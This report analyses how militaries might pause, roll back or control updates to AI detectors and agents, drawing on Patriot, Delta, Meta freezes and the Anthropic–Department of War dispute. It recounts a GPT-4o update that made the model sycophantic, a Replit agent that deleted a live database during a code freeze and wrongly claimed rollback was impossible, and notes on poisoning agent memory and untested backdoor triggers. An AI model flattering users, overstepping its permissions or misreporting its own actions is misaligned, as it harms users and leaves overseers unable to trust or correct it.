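| Hold new versions | An attack is likely within days | The commander of the units that share the system | A set date, unless the commander renews it |
| Stop learning in use | The enemy may be feeding the system false reports | The officer responsible for the system | Someone has checked what the system learned |
| Suspend one function | The detector labels an ambulance as a troop carrier | Any commander whose unit uses the function | A corrected version passes its tests |
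| Suspend the whole system | An intruder may control the node | The duty officer on the spot | Engineers restore a configuration they trust |

Pausing new versions doesn't prevent a system from changing itself. Suppose the brigade's agent keeps notes on which reports the staff rejected and uses those notes when it writes later summaries. An enemy who plants false reports could change the notes without any engineer sending an update. The staff can stop the agent from saving notes, but the agent still has to read the day's reports.

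Some changes should go ahead during any hold, including urgent security fixes, the cancellation of stolen logins and additions to the list of protected sites. That list is reference data and therefore part of the configuration, so a technician who froze the whole configuration would keep a new field hospital off the list.

Software can also suspend a function by itself. The Belfer Center describes warning systems that look for civilians near a target and can pause an engagement when they detect a risk.

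RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore university, suggests asking whether a response to an AI warning is visible to others and whether it is reversible. The enemy probably won't notice a hold on updates, and the commander can lift it in minutes, so it shouldn't need approval from the top. Suspending a function used in air defence is also reversible, but an aircraft may get through while the function is off.

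A hold on updates needs an end date because a node that receives the order and then loses its link won't receive notice that the hold is over, and might stay on version 7 for weeks. The order to hold, like an order to withdraw a faulty update, won't reach a node that is already cut off.

### The case for holding updates, and the objections

The case for pausing updates rests on four premises. One is that *errors do more harm in a crisis*. In peacetime, an analyst who sees a mislabelled ambulance can report the error the next morning, but during an attack somebody may fire at the ambulance. Installing an update can also take a system out of action. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) records that the US Army changed its Patriot air-defence software six times during the 1991 Gulf War, and that crews had to shut the system down for at least one to two hours each time.

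But errors in the old version also do more harm during a crisis, and Patriot is again the best-known example. Its computer made a small timing error that grew the longer it ran, so the radar searched for incoming missiles in slightly the wrong place. After about 20 hours, the search area had shifted by 137 metres, enough to lose the target. The project office received Israeli data showing the problem on 11 February 1991 and released corrected software on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, until 26 February. The day before it arrived, a battery there had been running for over 100 hours and its search area was off by 687 metres. The battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

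Arranging wartime transport caused that delay. Nobody had ordered a pause, but one would have had the same result. Even without the update, crews could reset the error to zero by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The project office warned them on 21 February about "very long run times" but didn't tell them how long was too long. When a commander holds back a fix, users need to know exactly how to work around the fault.

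Known security flaws pose a similar problem. Once a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw, so pausing updates can be more dangerous after the fix is published than before.

A second premise is that *there is less time for review*. RSIS notes that faster warnings can shorten the time leaders have to interpret events and consult allies, and the people who would review an update may be busy with the same crisis. The objection to pausing is that the enemy adapts in the meantime. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army journal article by West, Keene and colleagues, describes how Russian forces began using camouflage and decoys in mid-2022 that confused the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian soldiers and remote volunteers retrained the model on new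 pictures, and the drones had a working update within days. The account is second-hand and gives no accuracy figures.

West and colleagues want armies to prepare for this by building a system that can produce, check and deliver an update in 24 to 72 hours. Senior officials would approve limits in advance, such as which types of model a unit may install, so that the unit could make changes within them without waiting for full certification. Australia doesn't have such a system yet. The system would shorten review, but someone would still have to look for mislabelled ambulances.

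The third premise is that *users have no time to relearn*. The experiment with Marvin showed that even a more accurate version can make a team perform worse at first. However, a frozen model also gets worse when the enemy brings in a new vehicle, so its users may have to relearn too, with no update notice to warn them. Training can also partly keep up with updates. Ukraine, for example, sends mobile teams around its units to keep Delta users' skills current.

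Finally, *allies need predictable behaviour*. An ally that has planned around version 7 of a model won't want it to change overnight. But a frozen model's accuracy can also change that quickly, for example when snow falls, and allies can't tell this from the version number, which stays the same.

### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's Delta system is the main counterexample to the case for a pause. It began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, and now also handles drone video, mission planning and secure messages. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, Delta gained more than 40 features in 2022, the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion. Its lead developer counted over 30 releases that year, or about one every 12 days. Pausing updates until the crisis ended would have left Ukraine without new releases for years.

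Ukraine has also updated Delta's AI for detecting equipment several times during the war, according to its Ministry of Defence. RBC-Ukraine reports that the AI is up to 70% accurate and takes 2.2 seconds on average to detect equipment. If the software is wrong at least 30% of the time, Ukraine has a lot to gain from improving it.

Delta is weaker evidence on whether to replace an AI model just before an attack. A count of releases doesn't show how many caused faults. Several of the functions CSIS describes, such as a timetable that stops drone crews from jamming one another, don't depend on an AI model. A fault in a timetable is easier to notice than an occasional error by a detector, such as mislabeling an ambulance. Delta also runs in the cloud, so its developers can probably correct a bad release for most users at once, while the brigade's engineers can't send a correction to a node without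 a link.

### Civilian change freezes

Technology companies have long paused software changes at busy times, such as the Christmas shopping season. Their experience suggests that pausing every change is wasteful. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's Prime Video freezes changes during major live sport, although only about 5% of its changes lead to incidents.

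Meta used to block all changes at such times, and later asked experts to name the riskiest parts of its code. It now uses a statistical model that estimates the risk of each change from factors such as its size and whether the same files have caused outages before. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on past data. The experts' rules would have held 27% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. The model would have caught 61% while holding the same number of changes.

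In the winter of 2023, Meta held only 16% of changes, and engineers got about a third of those through by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went ahead and there were 52% fewer outages, so outages per change fell by about two thirds. There was no control group, and Meta may have improved in other ways that year. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that only a complete freeze is safe. Meta (2025) adds that during a major event in 2024 it made over 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with minimal effect on its services. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large company that has also moved away from holiday freezes, but this may be Meta, since both call changes "diffs".

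Meta also shows how exceptions can work. During a three-day hold in July 2023, the model stopped 26% of changes. Engineers released 8.8% of all changes by choosing a reason that Meta had approved in advance, and managers approved another 0.28%. The remaining 17% or so had to wait. An armed force could likewise list acceptable reasons before a crisis, so that most exceptions don't need a senior officer's approval.

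However, risk scores miss some dangerous changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) found that holding the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 19% of those that caused serious outages. Holding half of all changes would still have missed 15%. The scores also depend on long records of past failures, which a brigade doesn't have. A general language model is a poor substitute. When Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few examples and asked it to judge Prime Video's changes, it caught 78% of the risky ones, but only 16% of its warnings were right. Newer models may do better. AI updates are also harder to score than ordinary code, because retraining can change millions of weights at once and leave no line to inspect.

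A freeze can also move risk to the days before and after it. *Avoid code freezes*, Ministry of Justice guidance for British government software teams, warns that people rush out unfinished work before a freeze and release a large batch after it. It accepts a freeze only under strict conditions, including a limit of a few days and a clear process for exceptions. It also notes that the people who approve exceptions may be unreachable during an emergency, so the brigade should name deputies.

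There is less evidence on how much harm the backlog does. Agile Alliance's *How to Navigate a Code Freeze* reports an expert panel's view that the first weeks after a long freeze often bring many incidents. CroCoder's *The Real Cost of Holiday Feature Freeze*, a company blog post, describes a rise in completed changes at the software firm Sentry after a holiday freeze. This suggests that a backlog existed, but it doesn't show that faults increased.

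Suppose the brigade has held back five updates, each with a 2% chance of a serious fault. The chance that at least one is faulty is about 10%, whether the brigade installs them together or a week apart. But if it installs them together and something breaks, engineers have to consider five updates as possible causes, as well as ten pairs of updates that may work separately but not together. After a hold, the brigade should therefore install the most valuable update first and wait before installing the next.

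### How long to hold an update

A hold avoids the risk of a new fault during the crisis, and this benefit doesn't grow with time. The cost does grow, because the brigade goes without the improvement for another day. Let p be the chance that the update has a serious fault, C the cost of that fault during the crisis, and v the value of the update per day. Holding the update until the crisis ends is better than installing it now if the crisis will last fewer than

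p × C ÷ v days.

Suppose an update has a 2% chance of a fault that would cause a loss of 100 units. Installing it now means an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. If the update is worth 0.1 units a day, holding it back is right for up to 20 days. If it closes a security flaw that causes a loss of 0.5 units a day, the limit is 4 days.

| Chance of a serious fault | Ordinary update (0.1 a day) | Security fix (0.5 a day) |
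|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 days | 1 day |
| 2% | 20 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 50 days | 10 days |

But if the crisis will clearly last 60 days, installing the ordinary update at once is better than waiting 20 days first. Installing it at once has an expected loss of 2 units. Waiting raises that to 4, because the brigade loses 2 units of benefit during the delay and then takes the same risk.

The rule also assumes that a fault would do no harm after the crisis. If it would still do 20 units of harm in peacetime, holding the update reduces harm by only 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 units, and the limits fall to 16 days and about 3 days.

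A short hold for review is often better than installing an update at once or waiting for the crisis to end. Suppose a two-day review would reduce the chance of a serious fault from 2% to 0.5%. That would lower the expected loss by 1.5 units, while the delay would add 0.2 units for the ordinary update and 1 unit for the security fix, so the review is worthwhile for both.

The numbers are hard to estimate. If 2 of the last 100 updates had serious faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which puts the limit for the ordinary update between 2 and 70 days. The rule can't settle a close case, but using it requires a commander to state what an update is worth and how long the crisis is likely to last. It also shows why applying the same policy to all updates is a mistake.

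### The American 30-day target

US policy gives more weight to the drawbacks of delay. In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth told the US defence department's AI office to arrange deliveries so that the newest commercial models can be in use within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.

Hegseth's main reason is that military AI is a race that the faster side will win. Commercial models are improving quickly, so a force that uses models months or years old gives up an advantage. He also wants units to try new tools and report back within days, so that updates arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. He acknowledges the risk but writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

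The decision rule partly supports this argument. Holding the ordinary update for 30 days would lose 3 units and save only 2. But a new commercial model is a much bigger change than a patch, so it probably has a higher chance of a serious fault. If that chance were 5%, a 30-day hold would be worthwhile. The memorandum doesn't estimate the risk or the benefit, so it doesn't show that speed is worth more.

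The target allows short pauses. It requires the office to make fast delivery possible, but doesn't require every commander to install a model on the day it arrives. A brigade could delay installing a model for four days during an attack and still have it in use within 30 days.

The incentives may discourage pausing updates. The memorandum calls for monthly reports on how fast the department's main AI projects deploy, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". The public text has no procedure for pausing updates in a crisis. If the department also counted the serious faults each update caused, a commander who held back an update for good reason would have some evidence to cite.

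### Automatic circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* on a stock exchange halts trading automatically when prices move too fast. The New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges then added circuit breakers for individual shares.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes something similar for war, because opposing AI systems could escalate a small clash faster than people can intervene. The proposal would measure escalation by such things as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, AI systems on all sides would pause or reduce offensive action but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was happening. International treaties would require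 every state to build this into its systems.

This would suspend only the attack function and wouldn't by itself stop updates. The paper acknowledges two serious problems. Nobody can halt both sides of a war the way an exchange can halt every trader at once, and an aggressor might take what it wants while staying below the threshold. The paper proposes measures that detect subtler aggression and rules that let defenders respond in proportion. It accepts that defenders may still lose some battles so that a wider war can be avoided.

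False triggering is another problem. An enemy could fake activity on three fronts, or spoof the sensors that feed the measure, and then attack by hand while the defender's systems are paused. An intruder in one ally's network might do the same. Even without an enemy, software that checks the measure every hour and wrongly trips once in 1,000 checks will cause a false halt about every six weeks.

Requiring two independent sources to agree would reduce chance errors to about one in 114 years. But if each source detects 90% of real escalations, both will detect the same escalation only 81% of the time. An enemy who can spoof both sources can also still trip the breaker at will.

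A false halt isn't always harmful. RSIS notes that Soviet systems warned of a possible missile attack in 1983, and that Russian leaders had to judge whether a Norwegian rocket was a threat in 1995. In both cases, time to reassess was valuable, and a breaker is meant to give people that time.

Automatic triggers seem much better suited to holding updates than to stopping weapons. The brigade loses 0.1 units if a false alarm holds the ordinary update for a day, but people may die if it turns off air defence for an hour. An enemy could still fake an alarm to keep a known security flaw open. Exempting security fixes from the hold removes most of that incentive, and an automatic hold could expire after 24 hours unless an officer renews it.

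### When one ally pauses and another updates

Suppose the brigade holds version 7 while an allied battalion installs version 8. If the versions disagree on 7% of images, as in the earlier test, the two forces will label 70 of the same 1,000 vehicles differently. Kreps imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed but use different AI settings. One fires as soon as the system recommends it and the other waits for human review, so the teams delay the strike, watch the same area twice and waste aircraft fuel.

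The allies could all pause updates together, but then an ally facing new camouflage couldn't adapt. They could also let each country decide, provided that every report carries the version number of the system that produced it and everyone knows each version's main faults. When the battalion reports a troop carrier and the brigade sees an ambulance, the brigade's staff would then know that version 8 makes this mistake. The staff should also be careful when the versions agree, because both probably learned from many of the same images, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than two independent sightings.

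Allies could each change their own software more freely if the format of shared reports stayed fixed. Delta's developers release new functions often, but in 2024 they also tested five data-exchange standards at a NATO exercise, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024). A shared format lets one ally's software read the word "ambulance" in another's report, but the two allies' detectors may still apply that word to different vehicles.

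Kreps recommends exercises that give several units identical inputs and compare their responses. The brigade and the battalion could do a small version of this during the crisis by running both detectors on 50 images that both units are allowed to see. At one image a second, this takes less than a minute, and the staff can then discuss every disagreement. For vehicles that both forces may attack, the battalion could also keep version 7 running beside version 8, if its computers have the capacity, and send any disagreement to a person.

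Security fixes need a stricter agreement, because one ally's pause can endanger the rest. If the brigade leaves a flaw unpatched, an enemy who breaks into its node may be able to reach the battalion through their shared network. The battalion might then disconnect the brigade until it installs the fix, and the brigade would lose the battalion's warnings during the crisis.

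## Rolling back a model or an agent

A pause doesn't help once a faulty version is already running. Suppose the brigade has installed version 8 of its detector, and the staff then find that it labels ambulances as troop carriers. A rollback would return the brigade to version 7. The staff have three other options, which people often confuse with rollback:

- *Suspension* also stops the mistakes, but it leaves the brigade with no detector.
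- *Repairing forward* means installing a newer version that corrects the fault. It keeps the other improvements in version 8, but nobody has used the repaired version before, so it needs testing.
- *Undoing effects* means reversing what people and machines have already done because of the fault, such as sending a drone to follow an ambulance.

Rollback changes only what the system does next. If operators restore version 7 of a detection model at noon because a newer version made errors, the map that an ally received at 11:00 still contains those errors.

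### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI used both a forward repair and a rollback when an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, went wrong. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update. It finished on Friday.
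- By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late that night, staff changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly.
- On Monday, they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The Decoder (2025) adds that free users got the old version back overnight and paying users later on Tuesday. So OpenAI needed two to three days to recognise the fault and another day to reverse it, although it could reach all the servers involved. It slowed the reversal to keep the service stable.

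Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It now thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

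Changing the instructions first would also suit a unit with a weak link, because a few kilobytes of text would cross the brigade's link in a fraction of a second. This could work for the agent, which follows written instructions. The detector has none, so the brigade could only change its threshold or suspend it.

### What a node can restore

Some parts of a configuration are much easier to restore than others. Commanders may most want to reverse the item in the last row of the table, even though it isn't part of the configuration.

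| Item | How to restore it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, instructions, thresholds | Load the stored files | Little, if the node kept the exact files |
| Tools and permissions | Load the old list | A cancelled login works again |
| Reference data | Load the old copy | A new field hospital disappears from the list of protected sites |
| Search index | Load the copy that matches the old model and library | A mismatched index finds the wrong reports |
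| Memory | Load a snapshot from before the update | The agent loses everything it has noted since |
| Messages sent, orders given, users' beliefs | Impossible | A correction may arrive too late |

The brigade should therefore roll back only the parts that might carry the fault, and keep its current permissions and list of protected sites. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on restoring AI agents, cites a case in which single-use access tokens reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of the software that stored them.

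The search index and the memory need a *matched snapshot*, meaning copies of all the related parts from the same moment. Suppose version 8 of the agent introduced a new embedding model for search. If staff restore the old embedding model but keep the new index, the old and new embeddings aren't comparable, and a search for "bridge" may return reports about fuel.

A fault can persist after a rollback if the agent keeps its memory. If version 8 wrongly noted that "troop carriers use the hospital road", version 7 will read the note and repeat the mistake. The staff could delete only version 8's notes if each note is labelled with the version that wrote it. This is harder if the agent merges old and new notes, because the merged note may not show where each part came from.

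*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters to restore an agent's files and its *context*, the text the model reads before each step, to the same point. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted 82 long engineering tasks and could return to an earlier checkpoint when it got stuck. A full return restored both the files and the context and added a short note on what had gone wrong.

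| What the agent could restore | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Context only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than not rolling back at all, because the files still contained changes that the agent no longer had a record of. The note also helped, probably because the agent tended to repeat its mistake without it. The brigade's agent would likewise need a record showing that version 8 had been in use and why the staff removed it.

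Even so, going back often failed to rescue a run that was already failing. Starting from 50 failed runs, the agent completed 30% of the tasks when it could go back and 8% when it could only continue.

A rollback can also leave data behind in the server's KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation at each step. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of seven model families in which leftover results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. The risk is greatest when a server keeps one session open throughout, so the brigade should clear the cache or restart the server as part of any rollback.

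### Replit, July 2025

An agent can be wrong about whether a rollback is possible. In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software for users, deleted the live database of one user, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze. According to Lemkin's account, quoted in a press report stored in the AI Incident Database, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but he then found that the rollback worked.

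Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or been unaware of the options. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which described a rollback that reverted edits, database changes and the AI's conversation together, much like a matched snapshot.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. A headquarters should rehearse a rollback to find out what it can restore, then keep the steps on paper. The freeze also failed to stop the agent, which could still delete live data. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a planning-only mode for the agent. The brigade should also keep its snapshots where the agent has no permission to change them.

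### Cancelling one step with another

When operators cannot restore an earlier state, they can sometimes cancel a completed step with a new one, which database engineers call a *compensating transaction*. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes how to use these transactions for long jobs made of several steps. Each step has its own compensating step. If a job fails after its third step, the system compensates for the third step, then the second, then the first.

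Compensation reverses the effect of one action while keeping later changes. Suppose a job books a seat on a flight that already has 80 bookings, and five other people then book, bringing the total to 86. To cancel the job's booking, the system must subtract one from 86. Restoring the old figure of 80 would also erase the other five bookings.

The same applies to the brigade's shared map. Suppose one wrong detection leads the agent to reserve a drone, mark a road as closed and warn an allied battalion to avoid it. The staff should correct the warning, remove the agent's closure mark and release the drone. They should not restore the old map, because that would also delete any mine warning that engineers have since added to the road.

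In war, compensation often fails:

- *Some actions have no compensation.* Garcia-Molina and Salem give firing a missile as an example.
- *Other people may already have acted.* An example on Safari Books Online describes a bank that credits an account by mistake and grants a loan on the strength of the balance. Correcting the balance doesn't cancel the loan, and the customer may already have spent the money on a new business. A battalion that has changed its route can turn back, but it can't recover the fuel, or its secrecy if the enemy saw it move.
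- *The correction may not arrive.* If the link fails after the warning has gone out, the battalion may keep avoiding a safe road for three days. A correction can also hint at the source of the original report.
- *The compensating step can itself fail.* Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing a second way of doing it, or having a person repair the fault and run it again.

Compensation can also be the wrong choice. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe *forward recovery*, in which the system finishes a job instead of cancelling it. If half a convoy has crossed a bridge because of a bad recommendation, bringing the rest across may be safer than ordering the first half back.

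### Undo for agents that act on other systems

Restoring an agent after a crash can make it repeat something it has already done. *ACRFence* gives the example of an agent that pays $500 to Bob, who also controls a receipt service the agent uses. After the payment, Bob's service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The system restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again. Banks usually catch repeated payments by their reference number, but a language model may write a different number the second time, so the bank treats the request as new. A restored military agent might similarly request the same supply convoy twice.

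*ACRFence* surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that an action happens exactly once. It proposes a log of external actions that the system checks after every restore. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works only if somebody has correctly identified which actions are irreversible.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can undo an agent's changes to a remote database as well as to its local files. Before each change, the system saves the rows that the agent is about to alter. To roll back, it restores those rows in reverse order, then restores the local files and programs. If it can't prepare a way to undo a request, it refuses the request. In a test on 50 database tasks, the system added only 3% to the total time.

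Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the agent's part of the database between the save and the rollback. That may be true of a private notebook, but not of a map that three nations edit, where restoring the saved rows could erase an ally's newer entry. The system also can't reverse what people did after reading the wrong entry.

Delaying an action is often easier than undoing it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which agents made fewer irreversible mistakes when a buffer held their external actions for checking. The brigade could hold supply requests for ten minutes, which would rarely matter, but it couldn't hold a warning of incoming missiles that long.

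Few systems have any of these protections. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability". Most of the systems it covers don't record which decisions relied on which memory. If staff find that a memory was false, they can delete it, but they have no list of the actions to correct.

### Returning to an old version on purpose

A node protected against rollback attacks refuses older software, so headquarters needs an exception that an enemy can't use. The IETF's rules for update manifests provide one. The node checks the manifest's sequence number, not the software's version number. If version 8 arrived under manifest 41, headquarters can sign manifest 42 for version 7, and the node will accept it because 42 is higher than 41.

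If the node has kept version 7, only the manifest has to cross the link, which for the brigade means a few kilobytes instead of 40 gigabytes. The engineer David Brown (2018) suggested this to the IETF's working group as a way to roll back a battery-powered device whose maker worried about the energy needed to receive the old software again.

A node with two storage slots can easily lose its last working version. Suppose version 7 is in slot A and the faulty version 8 is running from slot B. If headquarters sends version 9 as a repair, the node will write it over version 7. If version 9 is also faulty, the brigade has no working version to return to. The brigade should therefore return to version 7 before installing version 9, so that version 9 overwrites version 8.

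Headquarters could also prepare for an outage by signing manifest 42 in advance and giving it to the brigade with version 8. The staff could then return to version 7 without a link to headquarters. An enemy who stole the manifest could also use it to restore version 7, so it should expire and work only on the brigade's own nodes.

The old version may have a security flaw that the new one fixed. Signing it again would make the flawed software acceptable to every node that the manifest covers, and the IETF warns that an attacker who exploits such a flaw may gain control of the device. Headquarters has several alternatives:

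- It can combine version 7's weights with version 8's corrected software. This is a new configuration, so somebody has to test it.
- It can return to version 7 but block the route to the flaw, for example by accepting images only from the brigade's own drones.
- It can keep version 8 and suspend its labels for troop carriers and ambulances until a repair arrives.

The last option may be best when the fault is narrow and the flaw is serious. But if version 8 makes mistakes everywhere, the brigade may have to accept the flaw for a few hours and watch the node closely.

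### How many bad recommendations get through

The harm from a faulty version depends partly on how long it stays in use:

bad recommendations = recommendations per hour × share spoiled × (hours to notice + hours to reverse)

Suppose the brigade's system makes 60 recommendations an hour, and the new version makes 5% of them bad. Engineers at home notice after 6 hours, and their rollback order takes another 18 hours to reach the cut-off brigade. By then, the system has made 60 × 0.05 × 24 = 72 bad recommendations.

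The brigade would still receive 57 if the engineers noticed after one hour instead of six, but 18 if its own officers noticed after six hours and could act at once. In this example, permission to act locally reduces the number far more than faster detection at home.

A *local trigger* automatically returns the node to the old version. Suppose later sightings contradict 5% of a sound version's recommendations within an hour, and 10% of the faulty version's. The node counts the contradictions each hour and goes back to version 7 when the count reaches a limit.

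| Limit per hour | False alarms with a sound version | Average time to catch the faulty version | Bad recommendations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One every 13 hours | 2 hours | 5 |
| 8 | One every 4 days | 4 hours | 12 |
| 10 | One every 8 weeks | 14 hours | 41 |

With a limit of 8, the trigger would prevent 60 of the 72 bad recommendations. But over a 72-hour outage, it would have about an even chance of removing a version that worked properly. The brigade would then lose that version's improvements, including any security fixes, until somebody reinstalled it. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar risk with automatic checks on single actions. When a second AI model could reject steps it judged unsafe, GPT-5.4 completed far fewer tasks than with no checker, possibly because the checker also rejected harmless steps.

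The trigger can also fire when the model version is not the cause, since snow or enemy decoys might raise the number of contradictions under either version. If the node has the computing power to run version 7 silently on the same images, the staff can check whether the old version is doing any better. The trigger should act only once and then leave any further switch to a person, or the node might keep switching back and forth.

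Counting contradictions will also miss a rare fault. If version 8 mislabels an ambulance once in 500 recommendations, it adds about one contradiction every eight hours, too few to notice when three an hour is normal. For mistakes like this, a single confirmed case should be enough for an officer to suspend the function or order a rollback.

After the rollback, the staff still have to find the bad recommendations. The system made 1,440 recommendations in 24 hours, and nothing marks the 72 that were wrong. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take 12 hours. If the node stored the inputs, version 7 can process them again, and the staff can check only the cases where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 10%, an analyst could review all 144 cases in a little over an hour, starting with those that somebody has already acted on.

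## Who may change or withdraw a deployed model

The brigade's agent probably runs on a language model that a company made, and neither the company nor its government takes orders from the brigade. Either of them may be able to change the model or take it away. Arguments about this often mix up four different powers:

- *Changing* a model alters what it does, for example by training it to refuse certain requests.
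- *Disabling* a model stops a copy that is already in use.
- *Restricting* its use by contract forbids some tasks but leaves the model able to do them.
- *Ending supply* means providing no more new versions or support.

Who holds each power depends mostly on where the model runs.

| Power | The maker hosts it | A cloud company hosts it on a classified network | The unit runs it on its own hardware |
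|---|---|---|---|
| Change | The maker, at any time | The maker, but only by training a new model that the customer then accepts | The same |
| Disable | The maker | The cloud company or the customer | The unit |
| Restrict by contract | The maker, which can also check and block | The maker, but only on paper | The maker, but only on paper |
| End supply | The maker, and service stops at once | The maker, but the installed model still runs | The maker, but the installed model still runs |

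A manufacturer can still disable software on a unit's own hardware if the software has to check its licence with the manufacturer. Whoever runs the servers can also change a model's answers without altering its weights, as Anthropic did by accident in 2025. On a classified network, the cloud company has that power, but it gets much less attention than the model's maker.

### The Anthropic dispute

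The four powers were central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

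On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a risk under two statutes.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

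Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing any of this. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), found that the department had not rebutted the company's evidence on several points:

- Anthropic delivers the model to the department or a main contractor, and after that it can't access, alter or shut down the model.
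- A deployed model is static, so it doesn't change on its own.
- Nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.
- Cloud providers and the department test each new model before the department approves it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
- Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it has no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

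By then the department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining objection was that it couldn't trust the company.

These facts are strong evidence that Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during an operation. They are weaker evidence about the next model, because the tests use prompts that imitate normal work and could easily miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger. The California court pointed out that many suppliers of military software could add an unwanted function. That seems a good reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, not just Anthropic's.

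### Two courts and two statutes

The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as covering covert acts, not a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The evidence included an email of 4 March, the day after the designation, in which Michael told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

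On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied a different law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, manipulation doesn't require bad intent, and training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The court described the question as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

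The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since her case concerned a narrower statute. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The court was therefore concerned with the power to change a model before delivery. Running the model on a unit's own hardware does not protect against such changes, because a refusal trained into the model is part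 of its weights.

Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A trained restriction usually makes a model refuse particular requests while it continues to answer others. That could still be serious if a commander needs an answer to a request the model refuses. Refusals can also be too rare for a small test to find.

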